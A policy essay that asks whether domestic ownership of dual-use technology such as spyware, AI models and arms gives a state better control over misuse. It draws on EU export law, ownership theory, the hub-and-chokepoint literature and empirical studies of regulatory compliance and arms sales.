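# Does domestic ownership of dual-use technology improve a state's control over its misuse?

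## Ownership, jurisdiction and the kinds of misuse

Dual-use technology means goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military or security uses. The European Union's control list includes nuclear materials, lasers, computers and telecommunications equipment, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual-use export controls*. Governments restrict the sale of dual-use technology abroad because buyers may use it to cause harm. Many governments also hold that a country must build a sensitive technology at home to have a say in how people use it.

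That belief has spread with artificial intelligence (AI). Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, describes "sovereign AI" as a policy of placing AI models, infrastructure and data in the hands of domestic actors. Ray (2025), in *Sovereign remedies*, found that the stated aims of such policies include the view that governments must hold AI companies accountable through physical presence. A government that acts on this view may end up with a national champion, a domestic firm that it favours with money, contracts, protection or lighter rules. Chavez reports that France and Germany backed the AI developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha in 2023 with fundraising support and political help.

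### The claim and the usual reply

The claim is most persuasive for a state that both hosts and owns the producer. Such a state can inspect the firm's offices, refuse it permission to export, prosecute its managers and order it to cut off a customer. An importing state, which buys or uses the technology but does not host its producer, can do little of this directly, because the records, the managers and often the machines are abroad. Unlike a regulator, an owner can also replace the management and learn of problems from the board before the press reports them.

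The most authoritative version of this argument is in the United Nations' principles on business and human rights. According to the commentary in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 4*, states have the "greatest means within their powers" to see that companies they own or control respect human rights. Senior managers typically report to state agencies, and government departments have more room for scrutiny. But the passage is about state ownership. A private domestic owner gives the government no seat on the board, and some of the appeal of "domestic ownership" comes from confusing it with state ownership. Having the means to control a company also does not guarantee that a state will use them. A United Nations working group that examined state-owned firms concluded that the duties of states as owners had received too little attention.

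A private firm's home state is the one where it has its main operations and whose law binds it most directly. That state's main instrument is the export licence, a government's permission to supply a controlled item to a named foreign recipient. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), an "individual export authorisation" covers one exporter and one end-user or recipient outside the Union. The applicant must tell the authorities who will use the item, where and for what, and must keep records for five years, according to EUR-Lex. Items on the control list always need a licence. Surveillance tools not on the list need one if the authorities inform the exporter that the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights, and an exporter who learns of such a purpose must report it. However, officials decide before delivery, based on a declaration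 about future use, and their approval does not guarantee that anyone will later check how the item is used.

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, expressed a political version of the claim in Toulouse on 11 December 2023, days after the EU institutions had agreed on the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. He warned that Europe could end up regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent", according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says*. His complaint was mostly about competitiveness. He argued that Europe was far behind the Americans and the Chinese and that strict rules could make it lose the few leaders it had, not that rules on foreign products fail. Still, the phrase implies that a country first produces and then regulates, which is how believers in domestic control tend to think. Margrethe Vestager, then the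 European Commission's vice-president for digital policy, responded on competitiveness as well, saying that the Act would strengthen innovation and give firms legal certainty (ANSA, 2024).

A more direct reply is that the EU already regulates a great deal that it does not make. The AI Act applies to any provider that places an AI system on the Union market, wherever the provider is established, as the text in INNOQ's *Article 2* shows. Fines for the worst breaches go up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. This is market-access leverage, a state's power to set conditions on a foreign firm by threatening the firm's sales or service in that state. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. It found that nearly half of the companies that mention the AI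 Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, and that American companies are the largest group among these.

A company can mention a law in a disclosure without changing its product, and the article acknowledges that influence is not the same as impact. According to the Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets*, the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU standards to firms and governments elsewhere, seems to be holding up for physical goods but is under pressure in technology. The reply from Macron's critics has two further gaps that matter especially for dual-use technology. First, the threat of losing market access works only on a firm with sales to lose, so it does little against a foreign company that sells surveillance tools to a foreign police force. Second, the AI Act excludes AI for military and national-security purposes. The critics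 are right that a state can regulate technology it does not make, but they have not shown that it can do so for the uses that governments worry about most.

### Five meanings of "domestic"

"At home" covers at least five conditions: who owns the firm, where it is incorporated, where its engineers work, where its servers run and who its main customer is. Both sides of that exchange treat these as a single condition.

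Official and campaign documents differ on which of these counts. EuroStack's *Buy European* (2025), an industry campaign's proposal for public purchasing, uses ultimate corporate control, which covers the parent company's headquarters, majority ownership and insulation from non-EU law. The White House's *Executive Order 14093* (2023), on the US government's own use of spyware, defines a "United States entity" as any organisation formed under American law, including its foreign branches, regardless of who owns it. The European Union defines an exporter as the party that holds the contract with the foreign recipient and has the power to send the item out of the Union, also regardless of ownership. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) points out that even the narrower term "compute sovereignty" may refer to the territory where data centres stand, the nationality of the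 firms that own them or the nationality of the chip suppliers.

Larkmoor is an invented firm that makes software for analysing intercepted phone data. A Canadian fund owns all of the firm. The company and its engineers are in Ireland, it rents servers in Germany, and most of its revenue comes from the interior ministry of a country outside the EU.

| Sense of "domestic" | Country | What that government can do most directly |
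|---|---|---|
| Owner | Canada | Put pressure on the fund, which can replace the managers |
| Incorporation | Ireland | Demand company records, fine the company, rule on its export licences |
| Engineers | Ireland | Search the offices and question the staff |
| Servers | Germany | Seize or disconnect the machines |
| Main customer | The buying country | Cancel the contract, or threaten to |

Ireland is Larkmoor's home state, although no Irish investor owns a share. Suppose an Irish investor buys out the Canadian fund. Larkmoor becomes domestically owned, but the exporter, the licensing law, the offices and the staff do not change. Ireland could already inspect, license and punish because it was the host, so only any further control it gains from the sale is an effect of ownership. Much of the case for national ownership relies on powers that states already have through jurisdiction.

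International human rights doctrine also bases a state's duty on jurisdiction, whatever the owner's nationality. Principle 1 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights requires states to prevent, investigate and punish abuses by companies within their territory or jurisdiction. State ownership of a company adds to this duty but is not a condition of it.

European officials have had to make these distinctions when buying cloud services. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* scores suppliers separately on objectives that include ownership and decision-making, governing law, control of data, operating staff and the origin of software. Each objective receives a level from 0 to 4, and the lowest becomes the supplier's overall level, so European ownership cannot make up for exposure to foreign law. At level 1, "EU law formally applies with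 limited practical enforceability", so formal jurisdiction may give little control. The Commission concluded from its first tender that level 4, complete EU control, is not a relevant standard today, because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware. A draft EU law would extend the approach to national governments' purchases for critical public services, with criteria such as the location of infrastructure and control of the software supply chain, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*.

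These schemes protect the buyer by assessing whether a foreign power could read European data or cut off a European service. A supplier could reach the top level while another of its customers used the same product to hunt dissidents. Independence from foreigners is therefore weak evidence of control over misuse.

### Three kinds of misuse

Spyware is the easiest example of why "misuse" needs the same treatment as "domestic". The White House defined commercial spyware as software sold to give its user remote access to a computer without the owner's consent, to take the computer's contents, record through it or track its location. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. It gives the operator access to a target's private messages, location, camera and microphone, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *Rethinking How We Talk about Spyware Regulation*.

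The same post objects to the term "dual-use". In EU law, it contrasts civil with military purposes, whereas other writers use it to contrast good purposes with bad ones. Most of the reported targeting with Pegasus took place in peacetime, so a reader who looks for danger only in military uses will miss it. For that reason, the definition at the start of this section refers to "military or security uses", which include police and intelligence work. Both these uses and civil ones can be harmful.

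Three groups can misuse dual-use technology. Misuse by users is harmful or illegal use by private customers or criminals, such as a fraudster who writes scam messages with a commercial AI model. Misuse by client governments is abuse by a foreign government that bought the technology. One example listed in the White House order is gathering information on activists, journalists and dissidents to intimidate them. Misuse by the home state is abuse by the government that is supposed to control the firm.

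Whether a government counts as a misusing client or a misusing home state depends on its relation to the producer, not on the type of regime. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, the White House said that democratic governments, too, had learned that people within their own systems used commercial spyware on citizens without proper authorisation. Such a government was a misusing client if it bought the spyware abroad, but the same act would be misuse by the home state if the vendor were one of its own firms.

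A state may be good at preventing one of these kinds of misuse and bad at preventing another, because each requires different tools and motives. Criminal users harm the home state's own citizens, so its police have every reason to act. A client government's victims mostly live abroad, and the client may be an ally, so export officials have to weigh the victims' rights against foreign policy. An export licence can't prevent misuse by the home state, because nothing leaves the country. A court, a legislature or an independent inspector with power over the government could help. Giving the government more power over the firm may even make this kind of misuse worse, because a ministry that can order a company to cut off an abusive client can also order it to collect information on a journalist.

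The UK government (2025) describes states as regulators, customers and responsible users of hacking tools. The code it launched with France and other countries, *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025), has separate provisions for these roles. Its supporters undertake to limit exports to a specific end-user and a defined lawful purpose. Under a different clause, a judge or another independent authority should review a government's own use. The code is voluntary. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) notes that it had 27 signatories by July 2026, while British intelligence counts roughly 100 countries that have bought such tools.

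The 2023 US order brought only partial control. It barred federal agencies from operating commercial spyware that carried significant risks of abuse by foreign governments, using the government's purchasing power as a large customer to counter misuse by foreign clients. But it did not address spyware that the US government makes for itself, and it did not mention state or local police, as *Spy Games*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, pointed out. An assessment that looked only at foreign clients would overstate the control the order brought.

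### What counts as control

From here on, control over misuse means that the state knows of the misuse, has the legal power to stop it, is willing to use that power, and uses it in a way that ends the harm.

In the Larkmoor case, Irish control can fail at any of them. Officials may have only the customer's declaration of what it meant to do with the software. They may discover that the software runs on machines in the buying country, where Irish law gives them no power to act. They may have the information and the power to act but prefer not to upset a friendly government. Or they may revoke the licence, only for the ministry to buy an equivalent product from another country. This last problem is called substitutability, meaning how easily a refused customer can replace what it has lost. A related problem arises with open weights, which are AI model parameters published for download, because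 the developer cannot recall them even if its government orders it to.

Since all four parts are necessary, strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Suppose, for illustration, that each part holds in 80 percent of cases, independently of the rest. The state then stops misuse in about 41 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If national ownership gives the state perfect knowledge of what the firm's customers do, the figure rises to 51 percent. But if ownership also gives the state a stake in the firm's sales, and its willingness to act drops to 50 percent as a result, the figure falls to 32 percent. In real cases the parts are not independent, since an unwilling government may also avoid finding out about misuse. Still, the example shows why better access to a firm does not by itself give the state better control, and why the theories for and against ownership mostly concern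 its effect on willingness.

### Comparisons that would test the claim

Two comparisons come closest to a test. One compares home states with importing states on whether they discovered abuses involving the same firm's product, whether they acted, and whether the abuse stopped. If domestic ownership improves control, home states should do much better. However, producing countries also tend to differ from importing ones in many other ways, including wealth and the quality of their courts, and these could explain the gap. Unless some of the firms have foreign owners, better results for home states would also show only that hosting a firm matters, not that domestic ownership does.

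The other comparison follows a single firm through a change of owner, as in the imagined sale of Larkmoor. The product, staff and home state stay the same, so a change in how the state deals with misuse is more plausibly an effect of ownership. But real firms are often sold after a scandal, or just as the government rewrites its licensing rules, and people then attribute the effects of the scandal or the new rules to the change of owner.

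Both comparisons also depend on misuse that somebody discovered. A state with diligent auditors and a free press will find more abuses than a state that never looks, so counting known abuses can make the better regulator look worse. It is safer to compare how governments obtained evidence of misuse and how they responded to it.

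## Why owning the industry might help or hinder a state

Ownership of a producer matters mainly because a government can never list in advance every use of a technology that it wants to prevent. If it could, it could put the list in a contract or licence and punish any breach, whoever owned the producer. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) start from this limit and ask when a state should provide a service itself and when it should pay a private firm to do so. Their main example is prisons, but much of the reasoning also applies to a firm that sells surveillance software.

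### What an owner can refuse

Contracts leave some situations uncovered, and Hart and colleagues call the power to decide what happens then "residual control rights". In their model, the owner holds these rights. A manager runs a facility and can put effort into cutting its costs, which usually also lowers quality, or into improving quality. The contract covers neither activity. The government and the manager can both observe the results but could not prove them in court. If a change needs the consent of both, they bargain over it and split the gain equally.

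Suppose the manager of a surveillance vendor finds a way to operate without the staff who vet customers. In this invented example, the change saves €8 million, takes effort from the manager worth €4 million and leads to misuse that costs the public €6 million, so society loses €2 million overall. A manager who owns the firm makes the change anyway, because the owner keeps the €8 million, bears only the €4 million and needs nobody's permission. A manager employed by the state needs the government's approval, and the government counts the €6 million of damage. That leaves a gain of only €2 million to bargain over, which is less than the manager's effort is worth, so the manager keeps the vetting staff.

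Public ownership has a drawback too, because it can weaken the incentive to develop safeguards. Suppose the same manager could devise an audit log that exposes abusive customers. The work would take effort worth €4 million and bring the public a net benefit of €10 million. A private owner sells the idea to the government, receives half the benefit and makes a profit of €1 million. A state employee is in a weaker position, because the government can replace the employee and still use part of the idea. If 60 percent of the benefit depends on the employee staying, the employee receives half of that €6 million, which is less than the effort costs, and so doesn't build the log.

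Let e be the effort spent on cutting costs, c(e) the saving and b(e) the damage to quality. Society does best when c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, so that the last euro of effort saves one euro net of damage. A private owner ignores the damage and stops at c′(e) = 1. A public employee takes the damage into account but has too little reason to innovate, and stops at (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1, where λ is the share of the benefit that depends on that employee. Public ownership is therefore better when the damage nearly cancels the savings, provided that quality improvements matter little or that public employees have almost as much reason to make them.

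On this basis Hart and colleagues favour private production of weapons, where invention matters a great deal and a government can write performance requirements into the contract. But such requirements cover whether a missile hits its target, not whom a foreign customer aims it at. Hart and colleagues' discussion of armed forces is more relevant to misuse. A government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss the general at once. If a private company owned the army, the government would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might come too late. This is probably the best theoretical argument for ownership as a means of control, since an owner can act on a suspicion while a regulator usually needs evidence.

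However, the argument supports state ownership much more than private domestic ownership. If an Irish investor bought Larkmoor, the invented software firm from the previous section, they would have the same reason as the Canadian fund to ignore the damage. The model also assumes that the government cares about the welfare of its own society. When a client government spies on its exiles, most of the victims are foreigners, and a state owner may not count the €6 million of damage at all.

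Shleifer, one of the three economists, argues elsewhere that governments can address many worries about private firms through contracts and regulation instead of ownership. One of the prison cases shows how that can go wrong. The US immigration service hired the company ESMOR to run a detention centre in New Jersey. ESMOR had bid low on the assumption that it would pay low wages. It hired guards who had previously guarded goods in warehouses, which the contract allowed, but it broke the contract by skimping on their training. It also told guards not to share information with the immigration officials who worked on the premises. A riot broke out in June 1995. Even with its own officials in the building, the agency did not do what it could to enforce the contract. Statistical studies are needed to show whether public ownership does better in practice.

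### Watching and cutting off

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, make a different case for home states, based on jurisdiction. They observe that international networks for money and information tend to concentrate on a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the service that others already use. A state with authority over a hub can make it hand over information about everyone who passes through (what they call the "panopticon effect"). The state can also shut others out of the hub (the "chokepoint effect").

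Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it connected about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States used intelligence from SWIFT to go after organisations that funded terrorist groups, and in 2012 it joined Europe in forcing SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks, according to Lawfare. The banks that use SWIFT run it as a cooperative, so this power did not come from American ownership.

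Hosting the organisation was not enough either. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, but the EU had fragmented financial regulation and no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office. It could control SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously on sanctions, and they did so under American prodding. Farrell and Newman conclude that a state needs both jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to use it. On the internet, even the United States lacked some of these institutions. It could compel American technology companies to produce records about foreigners, but not to cut other countries off.

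Home-state law can also apply to a company's operations abroad. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold point out in *AI regulation* that under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can demand data from US-based companies wherever the servers are. Congress passed the act after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails it stored in Europe.

For dual-use technology, this kind of power should be greatest where the customer depends on the producer's machines, as with an AI model that runs in the developer's data centre, and weakest where the customer installs the software on its own computers and needs nothing further from the producer. The same power also makes it easier for the home state to misuse the technology. Michael Hayden, a former director of the US National Security Agency, said of surveillance through American companies: "This is a home game for us."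 The US government's own lawyers later found that one of the programmes launched after the 2001 attacks was illegal.

Hubs also lose their power if people can avoid them. Farrell and Newman say the oil market, for example, has too many suppliers for any single point of control. They add that states under threat look for alternatives. When Washington excluded the Chinese company ZTE from global supply chains, the Chinese government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Cutting off a customer may therefore work the first time but make the next attempt harder.

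### Why a home state may not want to act

The arguments so far concern what a state can find out and what it can order the industry to do. The arguments against domestic ownership are mostly about whether the state is willing to give such orders.

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of the firms it should restrain, can start when a country uses light rules to attract jobs. Lancieri and colleagues describe companies that move to such a country and share part of what they gain with it. Ireland offered low taxes and light regulation, and technology companies brought well-paid jobs and exports. The country then had more reason to keep its rules light, while the harms fell on other EU countries. Capture can therefore arise from hosting foreign companies, and national ownership can add to the risk if voters and ministers come to regard the firm as the country's own.

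A regulator may also depend on the industry for knowledge. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, expect problems where a few large companies know more than their regulators, outbid them for experts and exchange staff with them. They think the many smaller businesses that adapt AI models for particular uses are easier to regulate. If they are right, building up one national champion makes the industry harder to regulate.

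A more recent version of the argument concerns the American executive order on AI of June 2026, which directs government agencies to work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. The order mentions no other group. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that this lets leading firms help write the rules on who gets early access to new models, and so protect their own position. The argument is based on incentives and does not show that officials have overlooked any misuse.

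The state's double role as customer and regulator is a separate problem, because it arises even if every official is honest. *Special Treatment* (Perlo-Freeman 2016) illustrates this with British figures that are now about a decade old. BAE Systems, the largest British arms company, paid for only 12.3 percent of its research and development in 2013 and 2014. Its customers, mainly the British government and export buyers, paid for the rest. In 2003 the government ordered Hawk trainer aircraft from BAE for £800 million without a competition, partly to keep a factory open and partly to help the company win an order from India. Some reports suggested that buying an alternative, such as an Italian aircraft, would have saved £1 billion over 25 years. The defence ministry's top civil servant refused to approve the purchase until the defence secretary ordered him to. A government that has bought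 an aircraft partly to help sell it abroad is poorly placed to judge the export impartially.

Dependence on a sole supplier makes the double role worse. Between 2010 and 2015, the British defence ministry awarded 48 percent of its contracts by value without competition. For its contracts with BAE, the figure was 89 percent. A ministry can threaten to drop a supplier that has sold to an abusive regime, but the threat isn't credible if no other firm can maintain the ministry's ships or aircraft. A firm can also depend on the state, since a firm with only one customer has to listen to it. But BAE had more than one customer, and its largest was the US military, which it supplied mostly from its American operations.

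### What a refused licence costs

Governments face pressure to export because foreign sales can lower what they pay for their own systems. Suppose a country wants its own interception system, which costs €300 million to develop and €2 million per unit to build, and the home government needs 30 units. If nobody else buys the system, development adds €10 million to the cost of each unit, and the government pays €360 million in all. If seven foreign governments each buy 10 units, bringing total sales to 100, development adds only €3 million per unit, and the home government pays €150 million.

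Each of the seven sales needs an export licence. If every buyer pays the average cost, the home government pays 30 × (300/N + 2) million euros, where N is the total number of units sold.

| Licences refused | Units sold | Price per unit | Home government's bill | Cost of the latest refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | €5.0m | €150m | – |
| 1 | 90 | €5.3m | €160m | €10m |
| 3 | 70 | €6.3m | €189m | €16m |
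| 5 | 50 | €8.0m | €240m | €30m |
| 7 | 30 | €12.0m | €360m | €75m |

The first refusal costs the home government fairly little, because the other foreign buyers pay more and cover part of the loss. The last costs more than seven times as much as the first. If the foreign buyers' prices are fixed, every refusal costs the government €30 million (10 units × €3 million). Either way, refusing all seven costs €210 million. An importing state that objects to the same sales loses none of this money.

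The table assumes that the firm passes its savings on to the home government, and Perlo-Freeman gives good reasons to doubt that it would. The British ministry usually orders first, when nobody knows whether exports will follow, and pays for development up front. Foreign buyers want modified versions, which reduces economies of scale. Overheads are not really fixed, because they tend to shrink with a firm's revenue. A 2014 report that the ministry commissioned also concluded that lower unit costs were unlikely, and that any benefit would probably go to export customers or the firm.

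Economists disree on whether defence exports save the British government money. Chalmers, Davies and colleagues (2002), in *The economic costs and benefits of UK defence exports*, estimated that halving those exports would cost the budget between £40 million and £100 million a year, or 0.2 to 0.4 percent of defence spending. They put the one-off costs of adjustment at £0.9 billion to £1.4 billion over five years. Martin (1999), in *The subsidy savings from reducing UK arms exports*, calculated that cutting exports by a third would save taxpayers about £76 million a year. The results depend heavily on how far a study credits exports with lowering the defence ministry's own costs and how it treats public money for research.

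Even on the higher estimate, losing half of all defence exports would cost at most 0.4 percent of the defence budget each year, so refusing one licence to one abusive government will rarely matter to the treasury. Chalmers and colleagues concluded that the debate should rest mainly on non-economic factors.

The pressure can persist despite this finding. In a comment on that study, Sharp (2005) argued that lost export profits would remain a modest cost for as long as Britain kept buying specialised equipment from national suppliers. Perlo-Freeman, who is sceptical about savings, considers it more plausible that without exports some production lines would not survive the gaps between home orders. Losing those lines matters little to a government willing to buy abroad, but one that has promised to keep the industry at home needs other customers to fill the gaps, so its promise becomes a reason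 to approve doubtful ones.

### Control through market access

A state without an industry of its own does not have these worries. It can try to use access to its market as leverage instead. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford 2012) sets out the best-known theory of how far such influence can reach. A foreign company adapts to EU rules to sell in Europe, then applies the same rules elsewhere if that is cheaper than keeping several versions of its product. Having paid to comply, it may also lobby its own government to impose the rules on its competitors at home.

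*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets out the conditions under which a state's rules shape how companies behave in other markets. The state needs a large market, capable regulators and a willingness to enforce strict rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Companies must also find it legally, technically or economically impractical to behave differently in different markets.

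Surveillance exports fail the last condition because a spyware vendor can easily treat two customers differently. It can accept every European restriction on sales to European police and still sell the same program to a dictatorship. The Brussels effect is more promising against misuse by users. If an AI developer builds a safeguard against fraud into a model for Europe, keeping it everywhere may be simplest.

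A company that dislikes a rule can also leave. If it earns €5 million a year in a small country that demands a change costing €8 million a year, it is better off leaving. It would comply with the same demand if the market earned it €200 million a year. Lancieri and colleagues add a third option, evasion. Google scanned books for its search service in the United States, where copyright law gave it a defence, and still offered the service to Europeans. Evasion is easier for digital services than for factories, because a government can seize goods and buildings. For the same reason, a company with no assets or staff in a country can ignore that country's fines unless a court elsewhere agrees to collect them.

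The least predictable limit is the company's own government. In 2014, Bradford thought foreign governments could do little against European rules. Lancieri and colleagues expect AI to be different, because too much is at stake for other countries to let one jurisdiction set the terms. They foresee fragmented rules with occasional cooperation, and doubt that either the EU or the United States can impose its rules on everyone.

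Hacker and colleagues think that small countries can regulate the local businesses that use AI models, even though only a handful of states can enforce their rules on developers abroad. They suggest that states without that power form coalitions and work through international standards bodies, which usually give each national member one vote. These measures would help mainly against misuse by local firms and their customers, and would do little to protect residents from a foreign intelligence service.

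### How the arguments combine

None of these authors puts the competing effects into a single formula. The product below is an illustrative device, not a finding from the literature. Like the 80 percent example in the previous section, it treats the factors as independent:

chance of stopping misuse = knowledge × legal reach × willingness × (1 − substitutability)

Suppose a foreign ministry uses a surveillance product against exiles, and both the producer's home state and an importing state where some of the exiles live might stop it. Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and substitutability is the chance that the customer finds a replacement abroad. All values are invented.

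| Case | Knowledge | Legal reach | Willingness | 1 − substitutability | Chance of stopping misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importing state | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Home state, equally willing | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 27% |
| Home state, reluctant | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Home state, willing, easy substitutes | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5% |

If both states are equally willing to act, the home state is three times as likely to succeed, because it has twice the knowledge and one and a half times the legal reach. It loses that whole advantage if jobs, its own orders from the industry and the hope of further exports reduce its willingness from 0.9 to 0.3. In the last row, the home state does everything right but still does worse than the importing state, because the customer can buy an equivalent elsewhere. American officials faced that possibility when foreign companies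 sold encryption products.

Most of the home state's advantage in the table comes from hosting the firm. The effect of ownership alone can be seen if a domestic buyer takes over a foreign-owned firm already in the country, raising the state's knowledge from 0.7 to 0.8. Legal reach stays at 0.75 because the same law applied before the sale. A one-eighth fall in willingness, for example from 0.8 to 0.7, would cancel that gain. Cancelling the full advantage over the importing state would take a fall of two-thirds, so reluctance can outweigh the benefit of owning a firm much more easily than the benefit of hosting one.

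Willingness also varies with the kind of misuse. If the home state's own intelligence service is the abuser, the state's willingness to stop the misuse may be close to zero. The chance of stopping it is then also near zero, even if the state has perfect knowledge of the misuse and complete legal power over the company.

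## Statistical studies of ownership, arms exports and surveillance

The willingness figures in that table were illustrations. Konisky and Teodoro (2016) came close to measuring actual willingness in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, which compares how often American regulators punish public and private facilities that break the same environmental laws. Their study is probably the closest there is to a direct test of whether ownership improves control, because the facilities provide the same services under the same laws and regulators, and differ mainly in who owns them.

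### Public and private owners under the same law

In Hart and colleagues' model, a public owner has more reason than a private one to avoid harming the public. Konisky and Teodoro nevertheless expected public facilities to break the rules more often. A private power company can often pass the cost of cleaner equipment on to its customers, while the manager of a public plant has to ask politicians for the money. Punishment is also less effective against public bodies. A fine on a city's water utility penalises the people the regulator is supposed to protect, and a threat to close the utility isn't credible. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US federal government, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption through legislation.

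The main air pollution sample covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals between 2000 and 2011. Public bodies owned about 11 percent of the plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. The main drinking water sample covers 4,277 utilities between 2010 and 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Public bodies owned 89 percent of them. Konisky and Teodoro controlled for differences between states and between years, each facility's recent record, and the surrounding county's income, poverty, unemployment and ethnic composition.

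| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Air: breaking the rules at some point in the year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Air: "high-priority violator" status | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water: health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water: monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Air: any sanction after a violation | 1% less likely | No |
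| Air: a fine after a violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Water: formal action after a violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

Some gaps that look large as percentages are small in absolute terms. In an average year, about 5 percent of the power plants and hospitals were high-priority violators, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point.

The widest gap in compliance is in monitoring violations, where a utility fails to take samples, test them properly or report the results. Konisky and Teodoro consider these a better indicator of an owner's influence than health violations, which can result from poor source water. Monitoring violations also matter for control, because a regulator lacks information about water that a utility doesn't test. In this sample, public ownership was associated with worse reporting to the regulator, whereas the United Nations commentary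 on state-owned companies assumes that ownership lets a government scrutinize a company more closely. The city that owned a utility may still have known more than the regulator did.

The evidence on punishment is weaker than the evidence on compliance, because only the result for fines is statistically significant. The compliance gap also stops being significant when the air sample includes every type of large polluter. Wallsten and Kosec (2008) concluded in an earlier study of water systems that ownership made little difference, though Konisky and Teodoro argue that its results show several differences. Ownership also wasn't random, since governments may end up with the hospitals and utilities that are hardest to run, and county statistics only partly capture that. In *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Indiana University's press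 release about the study, Konisky cautioned against simplistic conclusions.

The findings transfer only partly to dual-use technology. They concern state ownership, so they are not evidence about a private Irish investor who buys Larkmoor. They also concern violations by the facility itself, whereas the main worry about a surveillance vendor is what its customers do. A regulator that hesitates to fine a public power plant might still be willing to stop a sale to a dictator.

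Two other differences suggest that the problem could be worse for surveillance technology. Pollution harms local people who can complain and vote, unlike most victims of a client government. Also, most of the public power plants belonged to local governments, and federal and state officials enforced the law against them. A national government that owned a surveillance vendor and licensed its exports would have to penalize its own company.

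*Private Implementation of Public Policy*, which draws on evidence from California water utilities, argues that governments can carry out unpopular policies more easily through private firms because politicians then avoid the blame. If that holds for exports, a minister may find it easier to make a private vendor give up a profitable client than to cut jobs at a state factory.

### Arms sales to abusive governments

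Every Western arms export needs a licence, so officials know who the buyer is and can refuse the sale. Arms sales are therefore a fairly good test of whether home states are willing to restrain client governments.

Counting customers that are not fully democratic is a poor way to run that test. Yanik (2006) counted 32 undemocratic or partly democratic countries among the buyers of American arms between 1999 and 2003, compared with 12 for France, nine for Britain and five for Germany. But the United States supplied close to 40 percent of the arms that developing countries received, so it may have had more customers of every kind.

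Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *The organized hypocrisy of ethical foreign policy*, studied the major weapons, such as aircraft, missiles and ships, that the same four exporters sent to developing countries from 1992 to 2004. They first estimated what made a country more likely to receive any weapons from a given exporter and then, among the recipients, what made a country's share of that exporter's sales larger.

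They rated each government's use of political imprisonment, torture and killing on a five-point scale and its level of democracy on a scale from −10 to 10. They used ratings from two years before the deliveries, because arms are delivered well after licensing decisions. They also controlled for wealth, military capacity, armed conflict, alliances, trade, distance and, for the European exporters, colonial ties. If export controls worked as the four governments had promised, abusive and autocratic governments should have received arms less often or in smaller amounts.

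| Exporter | Governments that abused human rights | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| France | No clear difference | Larger share |
| Germany | No clear difference | Smaller share |
| Britain | No clear difference | Larger share |
| United States | Larger share | No clear difference |

None of the four exporters was clearly less likely to supply a country because it was abusive or autocratic, so the table shows only the differences in shares. When Perkins and Neumayer singled out the worst offenders, the most abusive governments were also more likely to receive some American weapons, and Germany's preference for democracies disappeared. The exporters' interests predicted sales better. Germany, Britain and the United States were more likely to supply military allies, and France, Britain and the United States were more likely to supply important trading partners.

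This contradicts earlier work by Blanton (2000, 2005), who found that governments with poor human rights records were less likely to qualify for American arms and that democracies tended to receive more. Blanton used the value of sales agreements, which cover small arms as well as large ones, while Perkins and Neumayer used deliveries of large weapons. Perkins and Neumayer suggest that American officials may have applied stricter rules to small arms. They also point out that Blanton's models left out military capacity, alliances, trade and distance. They do not establish which of these differences explains the contradictory findings, so the American result is less certain than it appears in the table.

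Later work has tended to support the sceptical view. Hansen and Marsh (2014), in *Normative power and organized hypocrisy*, describe how EU member states exported considerable amounts of military equipment to Libya despite their common licensing criteria. Gaddafi's forces used European arms in the 2011 civil war. "Organized hypocrisy" refers to governments proclaiming one policy and following another. According to a post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, de Soysa and Midford's comparison of Chinese and American arms transfers also fits the literature on organized hypocrisy.

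A finding of "no clear difference" doesn't prove that human rights never influenced a decision. Perkins and Neumayer say their results describe general tendencies, are compatible with individual embargoes, and do not identify causes. Still, these results make it hard to believe that a state with the power to refuse a sale will usually do so.

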